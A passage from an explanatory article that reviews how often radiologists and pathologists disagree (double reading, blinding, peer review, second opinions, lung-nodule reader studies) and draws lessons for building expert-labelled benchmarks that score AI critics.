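Clinically pertinent findings were those that were relevant to the doctor's question or needed immediate attention. The researchers expected discrepancies in about 5% of cases but found class 2 discrepancies alone in 15.1%. Yet kappa for pertinent findings was 0.86, which is usually labeled "almost perfect" agreement.

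Both results are right, because kappa measured something much coarser. To calculate it, the researchers recorded only whether each report contained any pertinent finding. For example, one radiologist thought a 66-year-old woman's meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain, had grown, while the other thought it was stable. Both reports described a tumour, so they count as agreement, although her doctor would respond to them differently. Four of the 18 class 2 discrepancies were disputes about whether a known condition had progressed. All 11 class 1 discrepancies also count as agreement for kappa, since both radiologists had reported the finding.

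If about half the reports contained a pertinent finding, a kappa of 0.86 implies that the radiologists gave the same yes-or-no answer about whether there was one for about 93% of the 119 patients and different answers for about 8. But 29 pairs of reports were discordant, so in about 21 pairs the radiologists agreed that something was wrong but disagreed about what it was, where it was or how it was changing. A benchmark that asks experts only whether an answer contains a flaw could report an equally high kappa even if the experts often had different flaws in mind.

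Some of the class 2 discrepancies may not be disagreements. In five of the 18, one radiologist described a finding that the other did not mention, such as brain shrinkage in a patient with memory loss. The second radiologist may have missed the finding or thought it not worth reporting. A sentence that an annotator leaves unmarked is ambiguous in the same way, unless the instructions ask for a verdict on every sentence.

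This was a small study at one hospital, and the 95% confidence interval for the 75.6% runs from 67% to 83%. Nobody established the patients' true diagnoses, so the figures measure agreement, not accuracy. Most of the discrepancies made little difference to treatment. A senior colleague checked the first researcher's classification of the discrepancies but was not blinded to it. Guérin and colleagues decided against a blinded check because two blinded judges would have disagreed with each other, and someone else would have had to resolve their disagreements. The same problem arises when someone matches an AI critic's comments to an expert's.

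### When the second reader can see the first reader's conclusion

Guérin and colleagues think blinding is the main reason their rate was so much higher than earlier ones. They cite a meta-analysis of CT studies in which the rate of major discrepancies was 2.0% when the second radiologist could see the first report and 12.1% when they could not. This sixfold difference is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because there were only 5 studies with the first report hidden, compared with 43 where it was visible, and the confidence interval for the 12.1% runs from 4.4% to 29.4%. Researchers who blind their readers may also choose harder scans or record more kinds of finding.

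Breast screening allows a cleaner comparison because readers do the same job with and without blinding. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to call her back for further tests. The software can hide the first reader's decision from the second, but only some screening centres use this option. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the results for 1.12 million women.

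When the first reader wanted to call a woman back, a blinded second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time, and one who could see the decision disagreed 33.0% of the time. Seeing the decision therefore removed about one in seven of the objections a blinded reader would have raised. When the first reader had passed the mammogram, seeing that decision made no difference. At first screenings, the second reader called back an estimated 2.3% of these women whether or not the decision was visible.

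Raw agreement was almost the same with blinding (96.4%) as without (96.6%), while positive agreement, calculated from the same counts, was 64% with blinding and 68% without. The centres chose whether to blind the second reader, so other differences between them may have contributed. First readers also called back slightly fewer women where the second reader was blinded, and another reader's decision cannot have influenced them because they read first.

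The effect was much larger in a Dutch screening programme that alternated monthly between blinded and unblinded second reading. The alternation makes differences between centres a less likely explanation. The programme referred every woman whom at least one reader wanted to refer. The readers had disagreed about 57% of the women referred after blinded reading, but only 29% of those referred when the second reader knew the first reader's decision. Positive agreement was therefore 60% with blinded reading and 83% with unblinded reading.

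Unblinded reading produced more agreement but caught fewer cancers, 76% compared with 83% for blinded reading. Blinded reading also sent more healthy women for tests. The programme referred 3.3% of women after blinded reading and 2.8% after unblinded reading. Second readers who deferred to a first reader's decision to refer cannot explain this drop, because those women would have been referred anyway. The total can fall only if second readers refer fewer of the women whom the first reader passed, or if first readers refer fewer themselves. Seeing that the first reader had passed a woman may therefore have influenced the Dutch readers, even though it had no measurable effect on the English ones.

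Radiologists also disagree with their own earlier readings. Brady describes a study in which three experienced radiologists re-read 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans without knowing what the original reports had said. Half of those reports were their own and half were by other people. The new readings differed in a major way from 32% of their own reports and 26% of the others. With so few scans, the gap between the two figures means little, but the radiologists matched their own earlier readings no better than they matched a colleague's. Some apparent disagreement between experts is probably inconsistency from one day to the next, which a benchmark builder could measure by giving annotators a few items twice.

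### Peer review at work

Many radiologists also review one another's reports for quality control. The best-known scheme is RADPEER, run by the American College of Radiology. A radiologist reporting a new scan usually looks at the patient's previous one anyway, and under RADPEER also scores the colleague's earlier report, from 1 for agreement to 4 for a mistake that a radiologist should almost never make.

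O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski (2013), in *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, built a version of this into the reporting software of a Canadian group of outpatient clinics. Reviewers scored 1,705 reports. They agreed with 1,690 (99.1%), disagreed with 12 and praised the other 3. Disagreement was this rare even though the reviewers, unlike the original radiologist, could see the newer scan, on which an overlooked lesion might have become obvious.

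Part of the explanation is that the work was easy, since the pilot did not include CT or MRI and many outpatient X-rays are normal. But other RADPEER-style programmes, several of which did include CT and MRI, report disagreement in only 2.9% to 4.4% of cases, still far below the rates in blinded studies. O'Keeffe and colleagues mention a suspicion that radiologists are reluctant to criticise their peers. At another hospital, researchers read the comments reviewers had attached to scores of 1 and found criticisms that should have led to a 2. *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations* adds that a reviewer may be subordinate to the person under review.

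Missing reviews may also make the figures look better than they should. The software assigned 2,241 reports, and the reviewers never scored about a quarter of them. One of the ten reviewers left 74% of their assigned reports unscored. Some reviews were missing for technical reasons, such as old images that the system could not retrieve, but O'Keeffe and colleagues think that radiologists in RADPEER probably skip the most complex cases when they are short of time.

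The reviewers seem to have been right when they objected strongly. A committee looked at all ten reports with a score of 3 or 4 and concluded that every one contained an error, though its members knew that a reviewer had already objected. This suggests that the reviewers had high precision, but their recall is unknown.

Peer review is also an easier task than blinded double reading. A peer reviewer decides whether a colleague's report is acceptable, while a blinded reader has to search the scan and write a new report. A procedure's name does not always show which of the two took place. *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program* (Babar, Selby and colleagues, 2026) describes checks by a company that reports about 85% of England's lung screening scans. The company sends a random 5% of the scans that its radiologists reported as negative for what the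 article calls "blinded double reading", but the second readers see the original report and its rating before they give their opinion. Only the panel that handles disputed cases works without seeing the earlier reviewer's opinion. When a benchmark paper describes its annotations as "independent", it is likewise worth checking what the annotators could see.

### Trainees' reports checked by consultants

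Much of the recent evidence comes from hospitals where trainees report urgent scans at night and a consultant checks the reports in the morning. Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, studied 993 CT and MRI examinations handled this way at a hospital in Nottingham. Consultants made notable changes to 144 reports (14.5%), and 56 of these changes (5.6% of all reports) might have altered the patient's treatment. In 45 of those 56, the trainee had not mentioned the finding. The rate of notable changes was 21.6% for scans of the trunk and 5.4% for scans of blood vessels. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* found almost the same overall rate, 14%, in 1,250 CT scans reported by trainees elsewhere.

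The 14.5% rate is close to the 15.1% from Montreal, but neither confirms the other. In Nottingham one reader was still in training, which should raise the rate, and the other could see the first report, which should lower it. Dean and colleagues also counted findings that would not have changed the patient's immediate care, and these made up 88 of the 144.

It is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from inexperience. The Royal College of Radiologists cites a British study of urgent abdominal CT in which the rate of major discrepancies was 4.6% for trainees and 3.1% for consultants. In the CT meta-analysis, trainees and qualified radiologists had similar rates. In Nottingham, senior trainees did no better than junior ones, possibly because they took on harder scans. Replacing a benchmark's junior annotators with senior ones would probably improve agreement modestly.

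### Showing annotators a draft critique

A benchmark builder can save expert time by asking people to check a colleague's labels or a model's draft critique instead of writing error annotations from scratch. The radiology evidence suggests that checking existing work will raise agreement whether or not it improves the labels.

In the earlier example, experts A and B each have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Working alone, B does not flag 70 of the 200 sentences that A flags. If B sees A's flags first and defers to A on half of those 70, raw agreement rises from 86% to 89.5% and kappa from 0.56 to 0.69. But only 32 of the 70 are real flaws that B had missed, and the other 38 are A's false alarms. If B cannot tell them apart, B flags 16 more real flaws but also raises 19 more false alarms, so B's mistakes rise from 80 to 83.

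A draft from the critic that the benchmark is meant to score causes more trouble, because the critic then helps to write its own answer key. Take the earlier critic with 260 flags, 112 of which did not match A's. Its score depends on how many of those 112 the expert accepts after reading the draft:

| Unmatched flags that A accepts | Matching flags, out of 260 | Measured precision | Measured recall |
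|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (A works blinded) | 148 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| One in seven | 164 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Half | 204 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The critic's true precision is 0.69 and its true recall is 0.90. In English breast screening, roughly one in seven objections disappeared when the second reader could see the first reader's decision. If annotators dropped objections at that rate, the critic's measured scores would be only mildly distorted. If they dropped half, the critic would look more precise than it is. Text annotators may not behave like the English readers, especially as Dutch readers seem to have been swayed much more.

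Showing experts the draft can still improve their labels. Of the 112 unmatched flags, 36 point to flaws that A overlooked, and an expert who can recognise those flaws will produce better labels after seeing them flagged. The builder can keep that benefit by having experts annotate without the draft first, saving those labels, then showing the draft and recording what each expert changes. The first set of labels gives a figure for agreement that the draft hasn't influenced. If annotating in two stages is too expensive, the builder can copy the Dutch programme and hide the draft for a random share of the items. If experts agree with the critic much more often on the items where they saw its draft, the difference measures how far it swayed them.

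## Second opinions checked against later pathology

Second-opinion studies can sometimes show which expert was right, whereas double reading usually shows only how often experts differ. When a patient moves to a specialist hospital, a radiologist there often re-reads their earlier scans. If the patient later has a biopsy or an operation, a pathologist examines the tissue, and researchers can compare both radiologists' reports with the pathologist's diagnosis.

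### Musculoskeletal scans

*Second-Opinion Subspecialty Consultations in Musculoskeletal Radiology* (2016) covers two years of second opinions at one academic hospital on CT and MRI scans of bones, joints and muscles. Specialists re-read 3,165 examinations from elsewhere, 2,326 of which came with the original report. Two radiologists in specialist training compared each pair of reports. They recorded whether each difference was likely to change the patient's care and whether it involved detecting an abnormality or interpreting one.

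The specialist's second opinion differed from the original reading in a clinically important way in 610 examinations (26.2%). The rate was 36.3% in cancer cases (331 of 911) and about 20% in the rest. Pathology later provided a final diagnosis for 407 of these 610 examinations, and the specialist had been right in 334 (82.0%).

These counts are uncertain, because an earlier analysis of the same 2,326 examinations, presented at a conference, gave lower ones. *Second-opinion Consultations in Musculoskeletal Radiology* (Chalian, Del Grande and colleagues, 2013) reported 472 important differences (20.3%) and 102 examinations with both an important difference and a pathology result. The later abstract does not explain why either number rose. The total number of important differences rose by more than a quarter, even though the two people who graded the differences agreed closely in both versions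 (kappa 0.93).

### What the other 18% does to reference labels

In the remaining 73 cases (18%), the specialist was not right. The abstract does not separate cases where the first radiologist was right from cases where both were wrong. When two experts disagree on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence contains a flaw, one of them must be right.

If a generalist and a specialist each gave yes-or-no verdicts on the 1,000 items in a benchmark, and the rates from the musculoskeletal study carried over, they would disagree on 262 items and the specialist would be wrong on 47 of those. Settling each disagreement by coin toss would give about 131 wrong labels, so using the specialist's verdicts would be much more accurate. But with those verdicts as the reference labels, a perfect critic would be marked wrong on all 47 items and would match 82% of the labels on the disputed items.

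The specialist's 47 errors are a small share of the 1,000 items but can be a large share of the flaws. If the specialist flagged 200 items and 24 of the errors were false alarms, a perfect critic's measured recall could not exceed 0.88.

The 82% is not the specialist's overall accuracy, because it covers only disputed cases. Estimating overall accuracy requires an assumption about the cases where both experts agreed, which the study did not check against pathology. Let $e_G$ and $e_S$ be the error rates of the generalist and the specialist, and suppose their mistakes are independent. The generalist alone is wrong on 21.5% of items and the specialist alone on 4.7%:

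$$e_G(1-e_S) = 0.215 \qquad e_S(1-e_G) = 0.047$$

Solving these gives error rates of about 23% for the generalist and 6% for the specialist. They would agree on the wrong answer for about 14 of the 1,000 items, so the labels would contain roughly 61 errors, or more if the two experts tend to make the same mistakes.

### Brain scans, children's scans and myeloma

The musculoskeletal result is fairly typical. Geijer and Geijer list a neuroradiology study in which specialists re-read 4,534 CT and MRI scans and found clinically important differences in 347 (7.7%). When the researchers had a reference standard, the second opinion was more accurate 84% of the time. *Second-Opinion Interpretations of Neuroimaging Examinations by Subspecialty Radiologists* (Hatzoglou, Haque and Holodny, 2014) reports important differences in 61 of 285 examinations (21%) at a cancer centre. The second opinion was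 more accurate in 40 of the 43 cases with an established final diagnosis.

At the children's hospital where specialists had major disagreements with 22% of original reports, Eakins, Ellis and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 major disagreements (*Second Opinion Interpretations by Specialty Radiologists at a Pediatric Hospital*, 2012). They could establish the diagnosis in 96, from pathology, later scans or the course of the illness. The specialist was right in 83, the first radiologist in 9 and neither in 4. Their headline figure for specialist accuracy, 90.2%, excludes the four cases where both were wrong. Including those cases gives 86.5%, which is more useful to a benchmark builder because a wrong label is equally harmful whether or not another expert was also wrong.

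The specialists were right in 45 of 48 disputes over body scans but only 38 of 48 over scans of the head, neck and spine. With so few cases, some of that gap may be luck, but it is a reason not to assume that specialists are equally accurate on every subject in a benchmark.

*Subspecialty Second-Opinion in Multiple Myeloma CT* found important discrepancies between the first reports and specialists' second readings in 14 of 70 patients (20%). Its results cannot show how often pathology would have supported the specialists, because doctors do not biopsy every suspicious spot in a patient with myeloma, a cancer that can damage many bones at once. Four doctors set the reference standard by consensus after reviewing the scans and the patients' later progress. The two specialists sometimes disagreed (kappa 0.67) and settled their differences together before the comparison with the first reports.

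| Scans | Important differences | Second reader right, where checked | Main kind of difference |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Musculoskeletal | 610 of 2,326 (26%) | 334 of 407 (82%) | Interpretation |
| Neuroradiology | 347 of 4,534 (8%) | 84% | Detection |
| Neuroradiology, cancer centre | 61 of 285 (21%) | 40 of 43 (93%) | Evenly split |
| Paediatric | 168 of 773 (22%) | 83 of 96 (86%) | Not separated |
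| Myeloma | 14 of 70 (20%) | No pathology check | Detection |

### Missed findings and misread findings

The last column separates cases where the radiologist failed to see something from cases where the radiologist saw it but misjudged what it was. Eakins and colleagues show a pelvic scan of a four-year-old girl that the first radiologist called normal, although it contained a swollen, inflamed appendix. The radiologist seems not to have seen it. In another case, the first radiologist diagnosed hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, in a three-year-old boy, and the specialist recognised a tumour as the cause. The first radiologist may have overlooked the tumour or seen it without knowing what it was, and it is not possible to tell which from the report alone.

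In the musculoskeletal study, most differences were in interpretation, though not by much. The conference version counted 258 important differences of interpretation and 214 of detection. At the cancer centre the split was 30 to 31. In the larger neuroradiology study, missed findings were more common than misread ones. They also dominated in the myeloma study, where the specialists found lesions in 14 patients whose first reports had listed none. (The scoring scale called these differences in "interpreting" an abnormality, which shows how loosely researchers use the two terms.)

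Eakins and colleagues did not count the two kinds of error separately, but missed findings were clearly common. Fractures were the most commonly missed finding on head and neck scans after an injury, and 7 of the 18 major disagreements over body scans after an injury concerned scans first read as normal. In other studies in Geijer and Geijer's review, perceptual errors made up 26% of discrepancies on trauma scans from other hospitals, but 64% in a mixed set of re-read CT, MRI and ultrasound examinations.

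The mix probably depends on the task. Small holes scattered through a skeleton are easy to miss, while a bone tumour may be obvious and still hard to classify. Checking a long program for one bad line seems closer to looking for the holes, and judging whether a paragraph of medical advice is too relaxed seems closer to classifying the tumour.

An annotator who skimmed past the 1 gram dose in the back-pain answer will probably accept that it is a flaw once someone points it out, but one who considered the dose and judged it safe may not. A benchmark builder facing a disagreement can tell which happened by showing the annotator the sentence and asking for a verdict on it.

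### Which scans get a second opinion

Patients at referral hospitals tend to have more complicated illnesses, which raises the discrepancy rate. The way a hospital picks scans for re-reading can raise it further. Eakins and colleagues could study only scans for which a doctor had requested a formal second opinion. The first radiologist had read 29 abdominal scans of uninjured children as normal, and the specialists had major or minor disagreements with 17 of those readings. That proportion can't be applied to normal reports in general, because these children were ill enough to need a transfer and a doctor had chosen their scans for a second reading.

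The musculoskeletal study is less prone to this problem because the hospital required a second opinion on all outside scans. But such policies are expensive. Johns Hopkins (2026) told colleagues that from July 2026 its radiologists would stop routine second readings of outpatient scans and do them only when someone requested an exception. The new service would probably have a higher discrepancy rate than the old one, even if radiologists read scans the same way as before.

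The second reader also has advantages that have little to do with skill. They can usually see the first report, and may have a fuller history, earlier scans or a biopsy result. Hatzoglou and colleagues excluded 15 of their 300 cases because the cancer centre's radiologists had earlier scans or pathology that the first radiologist lacked. Many differences in information are subtler and harder to exclude.

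Seeing the first report can also raise the second reader's success rate in disputes. A specialist who is unsure may let the original wording stand and object only when the evidence looks strong, so the remaining disputes are the ones the specialist was most likely to win. Annotators of an AI answer normally read the same text, and ideally neither sees the other's verdict. A senior annotator would therefore probably win fewer than 82% of disputes with a colleague, even if the skill gap between them were similar to the gap between the specialist and the first reader.

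### Which disagreements reach pathology

The 82% figure in the musculoskeletal study excludes 203 of the 610 important differences because they had no pathology result. The specialist's true success rate across all 610 could be anywhere from 55%, if the specialist was wrong in all 203, to 88%, if the specialist was right in all of them. Both extremes are unlikely, but the missing cases are not a random sample, because whether a patient has a biopsy depends partly on what the specialist wrote.

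An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that in 100 disputes only the specialist suspects cancer, and the specialist is right in 80. In another 100, only the first radiologist suspects cancer, and the specialist is right in 60 to call the scan harmless. The specialist is therefore right in 70% of the 200 disputes. Now suppose doctors biopsy every patient in the first group but, reassured by the specialist, only 10 in the second. Pathology would then confirm the specialist's reading in about 86 of 110 cases, or 78%, because the study would miss many of the specialist's mistaken reassurances.

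Medical statisticians call this *verification bias*, and it can also make the measured rate too low. If the specialist were right in 90 of the 100 reassurances, the true rate would be 85% and the measured rate about 81%.

In *Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion on staging and management*, a study of head and neck cancer, second opinions changed the cancer's stage in 56% of 94 patients. They were right in 93% of the surgical cases, but only 30 patients had surgery. Tests of AI-written code can also check only some of an expert's judgments. If an engineer writes tests only for the reported bugs that a senior reviewer finds plausible, the tests will show how often the reviewer was right to believe a report, but not how often they were right to dismiss one.

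### Second opinions on the tissue itself

Pathology is a much better reference than a second radiologist's opinion, but a pathologist also makes a diagnosis by reading an image, in this case a slide under a microscope. Many hospitals therefore re-read the slides of referred patients before treating them. At the Mayo Clinic, Swapp, Aubry and colleagues (2012), in *Outside Case Review of Surgical Pathology for Referred Patients*, reviewed 71,811 cases and found 457 major disagreements (0.6%), meaning changes of diagnosis that substantially affected the patient's care. *Mandatory second opinion surgical pathology at a large referral hospital* (1999) reports a rate of 1.4% (86 of 6,171) at Johns Hopkins, not counting changes in a tumour's grade or stage. For the membranes that line the body's cavities, the Johns Hopkins rate was 9.5%. Mehrad, Chernock and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic discrepancies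 in mandatory slide review of extradepartmental head and neck cases*, report that earlier studies found major changes for 0.6% to 5.8% of patients.

These rates of disagreement are far lower than those for referred scans, but later pathology supported the second reader in about the same share of disputes. Swapp and colleagues had later tissue for 86 of the disputed cases. It supported the revised diagnosis in 73 (84.9%) and differed from it in 13. A low rate of disagreement therefore does not mean that the specialist is almost always right when the two readers disagree.

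Pathologists at the first hospital may also judge a dispute differently. In *Ensuring Diagnostic Integrity*, Patel, Bernacki and Zhang (2025) looked at cases from their own department that outside pathologists had reviewed in 2023 and 2024. The outside pathologists disputed about a dozen diagnoses, and the department changed roughly half of them after internal review. These cases are too few to estimate anyone's accuracy, and the department was judging its own work, but the result suggests that which diagnosis appears correct can depend on who reviews the dispute.

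Disagreement is much more common for some tumours. In *Histopathological Diagnostic Discrepancies in Soft Tissue Tumours Referred to a Specialist Centre*, specialists disagreed with 93 of 349 diagnoses (26.6%), and 38 of the disagreements were major. *Diagnostic Differences in Expert Second-Opinion Consultation Cases at a Tertiary Sarcoma Center* reported a discrepancy rate of 38%. In *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, a study of 240 pigmented skin lesions, misclassification was lowest when skin specialists gave every opinion, but the earliest melanomas were hard to classify consistently whichever second-opinion strategy was used.

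Musculoskeletal radiologists see soft tissue tumours, among other conditions, so some of the pathology diagnoses behind the 82% may be wrong. If those mistakes were unrelated to the radiologists' own, they would make the specialists look slightly less accurate than they were, just as imperfect labels make a good critic look worse.

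## Reader studies of whether a finding exists and where it is

In a *reader study*, several experts separately review the same fixed set of cases with the same information. This avoids two complications of second-opinion studies, which usually compare two readers who had different information, on cases that somebody had a reason to send for review. The setting is artificial, since the readers know it is a study and no patient's treatment depends on their answers, but experts who annotate a benchmark work in much the same way.

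### Breast biopsies read by 115 pathologists

Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, recruited 115 pathologists from eight US states. The researchers sampled 240 biopsies from registries in New Hampshire and Vermont, with extra cases of difficult diagnoses, and divided them into four sets of 60. Each pathologist read one set, with one slide per biopsy, for a total of 6,900 readings, and was told only the woman's age and the type of biopsy.

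The researchers sorted the answers into four categories of increasing seriousness: benign; *atypia*, an overgrowth of abnormal-looking cells that raises the risk of later cancer; *ductal carcinoma in situ* (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts; and invasive cancer. Three internationally known specialists had already read every biopsy independently, then settled their differences in four day-long meetings. Their agreed diagnosis served as the reference, and 75.3% of the answers matched it.

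| Panel's diagnosis | Readings | Same diagnosis | Less serious | More serious |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Benign | 2,070 | 87% | – | 13% |
| Atypia | 2,070 | 48% | 35% | 17% |
| DCIS | 2,097 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Invasive cancer | 663 | 96% | 4% | – |

Agreement was lowest for atypia, at 48%. Atypia lies in the middle of a continuum, so a pathologist can rate it as more or less severe than the panel did. Part of the overall disagreement comes from having four categories. When the same readings are scored only on whether a biopsy shows at least atypia, they match the panel 84% of the time.

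The panel found these biopsies difficult too. Its members agreed unanimously on 180 of the 240 (75%) before they met. Even if the other 60 were all two-to-one splits, two members picked at random would have given the same diagnosis only 83% of the time. Their first diagnoses matched the final reference in 90.3% of readings, but this figure overstates their accuracy because each member helped decide the reference. In one case, two members overlooked a tiny area of invasive cancer that the third had reported and the meeting confirmed, so a majority vote would have recorded the wrong diagnosis.

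Elmore and colleagues say there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patient outcomes better than the participants' do, and they do not assume the panel was right whenever a participant disagreed with it. For 17 biopsies, the panel was split at first and then settled on a diagnosis that differed from the participants' most common one. Using the participants' most common diagnosis for those biopsies, or excluding them, changed the results little, so a few unusual panel diagnoses cannot explain the disagreement between the panel and the participants.

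The 75.3% depends partly on the mix of cases. Atypia made up 30% of the test cases but is found in only 4–10% of breast biopsies in practice, and most biopsies are benign, so pathologists probably agree more often in their daily work.

The pathologists could tell, to some extent, when their readings were less reliable. They matched the panel in 81% of the readings they rated as easier and 62% of those they rated as harder. A benchmark builder can collect such ratings with almost no extra effort and use them to decide which items need another annotator. Agreement varied less with caseload. Pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week matched the panel 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five.

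None of this shows whether the pathologists were looking at the same part of the tissue. The panel had also picked the slide that best showed each biopsy's diagnosis, so the pathologists had less searching to do.

### Four radiologists marking lung nodules

The US National Cancer Institute formed the Lung Image Database Consortium to build a public collection of chest CT scans for people developing software to find lung nodules, small growths that can be early cancers. Armato, McNitt-Gray and colleagues (2007), in *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)*, used the first 30 scans to measure how much the reference labels depend on who makes them.

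Five institutions supplied six scans each, and each scan was read by four thoracic radiologists, one from each of the other institutions. All had at least 15 years' experience. They outlined each nodule between 3 and 30 mm across and marked smaller nodules and other abnormalities with a single point. In the first, blinded phase, the radiologists between them marked 71 lesions as nodules of 3 mm or more, but all four gave that label to only 24 of them (33.8%).

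That percentage understates agreement, because unanimity becomes less likely with each added reader. Positive agreement, calculated from the same counts and averaged over pairs of readers, was about 68%, close to the 65% for experts A and B in the invented table.

Each radiologist then saw everyone's marks, without names, and decided whether to add, change or delete any of their own. They did not discuss the scans and did not have to agree.

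| Radiologists who marked the lesion as a nodule of 3 mm or more | Blinded | After seeing the others' marks |
|---|---:|---:|
| All four | 24 (33.8%) | 27 (45.8%) |
| Three | 3 (4.2%) | 3 (5.1%) |
| Two | 15 (21.1%) | 12 (20.3%) |
| One | 29 (40.8%) | 17 (28.8%) |
| Total | 71 | 59 |

Agreement improved mainly because radiologists withdrew marks that nobody else had made. The number of lesions with at least two marks was 42 in both phases, while the number with a single mark fell from 29 to 17. Positive agreement rose to about 77%.

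In 21 instances, a radiologist stopped calling a lesion a nodule of 3 mm or more, usually by moving the lesion to another category. In 15 instances, a radiologist newly called a lesion a nodule of that size, and in 10 of those the radiologist had originally left the spot unmarked. Armato and colleagues point out that the marks cannot show whether these radiologists had overlooked the nodule or had seen it and dismissed it. Asking an annotator for a verdict on a disputed sentence has the same weakness if the annotator can tell that a colleague objected to it. Mixing in sentences that nobody flagged would make it harder to guess which ones were disputed.

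For 29 lesions of all kinds, the only radiologist who had marked the lesion deleted the mark after seeing that nobody else had made one, while at least one colleague added a mark after seeing the first radiologist's. This could happen because they revised separately, each responding to the others' earlier marks. A single round of revision can therefore leave two experts disagreeing as much as before.

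The other three radiologists probably did not overlook the 17 nodules that only one radiologist still marked, since they had seen the mark and could look straight at the spot. The radiologists probably disagreed about what counts as a nodule, or whether it reached 3 mm. They also disagreed about the category of 20 of the 102 lesions of any kind that all four marked in the second phase.

Some labels were accidental errors. A companion paper with the same main title, *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)* (2007), describes a check of 100 scans after both phases. The checkers queried 105 possible errors, and the radiologists made changes in response to 101, which removed the nodule label from 21 lesions. Benchmark builders could run similar checks for misplaced or mislabelled annotations before counting any disagreement as a difference of opinion.

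The finished database contains 1,018 scans. Of the 2,669 lesions that at least one radiologist marked as a nodule of 3 mm or more, all four marked 928 (34.7%). These labels were recorded after both phases, so the comparable figure from the earlier study is 45.8%, not 33.8%. That study had only 59 lesions, so chance could explain much of the gap. Its radiologists were also the most senior chest specialists at their institutions, which may have increased their agreement.

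### How the definition of truth changes a score

Anyone who scores software against these labels has to decide how many radiologists must have marked a lesion for it to count as a nodule. Suppose a program finds exactly the 42 lesions that at least two radiologists marked in the second phase of the 30-scan study, and nothing else. Its score depends on the rule:

| Radiologists needed | Nodules in the reference labels | Program's recall | Program's precision |
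|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 59 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 27 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The program's output is the same in every row. Under the loosest rule it misses 17 nodules and raises no false alarms, and under the strictest it misses no nodules and raises 15 false alarms.

*Assessment of radiologist performance in the detection of lung nodules* (2009) shows how much the definition of truth can change real readers' scores. Four thoracic radiologists independently marked nodules on 25 scans. The researchers used the marks of different combinations of two or three radiologists to build many versions of the truth, then scored the remaining radiologists against each one. Across these versions, the number of nodules counted as true ranged from 15 to 89. The radiologists' average sensitivity, the share of true nodules they marked, ranged from 51.0% to 83.2%,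 and their false alarms ranged from 0.33 to 1.39 per scan.

When a benchmark uses a single expert's labels, the scores depend on which expert the researchers pick. In *Automated quantification of PET/CT skeletal tumor burden in prostate cancer*, four readers marked suspicious bone lesions in 26 patients. Depending on whose marks served as the reference, the other readers' sensitivity ranged from 68% to 91%, and an AI model's ranged from 65% to 76%. A benchmark with one annotator would report one number from such a range, and people using the benchmark could not tell whether that number was near the top or the bottom.

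### Disputed nodules and nodules that everyone missed

Setio, Traverso and colleagues (2016), in *Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules*, describe LUNA16, a public contest that scored nodule-finding programs on 888 of the consortium's scans. Programs had to find the 1,186 nodules that at least three radiologists had marked. The organisers neither rewarded nor penalised programs for marking a further 1,104 nodules that only one or two radiologists had marked. They treated more than 30,000 marks on smaller nodules and other abnormalities the same way.

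Under this rule, a program doesn't lose points for agreeing with a minority of experts. But the rule also removes almost half of the candidate nodules from the test, and those are the ones radiologists most need help with. A critic benchmark could also leave a sentence unscored if only one of several experts flagged it, as long as it reported how many sentences this removed. Otherwise, a critic could score well on the few flaws the experts agreed on, and readers wouldn't know how much the experts disagreed about the rest.

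Setio and colleagues also examined the programs' apparent false alarms. They combined several programs and set the threshold so that the combination made 222 false marks, or one for every four scans. Research scientists removed obvious mistakes, such as blood vessels and ribs, and marks close to a lesion the radiologists had annotated. Four expert readers independently judged the remaining 127 marks. At least three of the four accepted 69 of them as nodules of 3 mm or more, the standard LUNA16 used for its reference labels.

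Nearly a third of the 222 "false alarms" would have counted as correct if the original radiologists had noticed them. Four specialists had read each scan twice and still missed these nodules, most of which were small or faint. The second reading showed each radiologist what the others had marked, so it could not have helped much with nodules that all four had missed. In the 30-scan study, it led to only one mark on a lesion that nobody had marked before.

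The new readers may have been too generous, because each mark directed them to a spot that software had flagged as suspicious, and the scientists had already removed the worst candidates. Requiring three of the four readers to agree reduces this risk somewhat. Accepting every mark that at least one reader approved would have raised the number from 69 to 108.

This kind of review can correct a critic's precision but only partly correct its recall, because experts see the additional flaws that the critic found but not those that the critic and the annotators both missed. If a benchmark builder adds the newly confirmed flaws to the reference labels, the critic that found them gains an advantage over critics whose unmatched comments nobody reviewed. Pooling unmatched comments from several critics, as Setio and colleagues did with several programs, reduces this advantage.

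Another option is to avoid counting doubtful false alarms. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* describes a test in which researchers ignored marks outside the known tumour in breasts with confirmed cancer, because those areas might contain cancers the original readers had missed. They could still count false alarms in healthy breasts.

### When a mark counts as a hit

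Some of the 222 false marks were close to an annotated lesion but too far from its centre to count as correct. Any test that involves locating flaws needs a rule for deciding whether two marks refer to the same flaw.

The simplest method, ordinary *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) analysis, ignores location. A radiologist gives each scan one rating for how likely it is to contain a lesion. *The FROC paradigm and visual search* explains that a radiologist who misses the lesion but suspects a harmless shadow elsewhere on the scan gets full credit. This makes it harder to tell experts from novices. Similarly, a benchmark that scores only the verdict gives full credit to an AI critic that rejects a flawed answer because of an imaginary flaw.

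*Free-response* ROC analysis (FROC) lets the reader mark as many places as they like and rate their confidence in each. The name comes from a 1961 hearing experiment in which listeners pressed a button whenever they heard a tone against background noise, without knowing how many tones to expect. For scans, researchers count how many lesions the reader hit and how many marks hit nothing:

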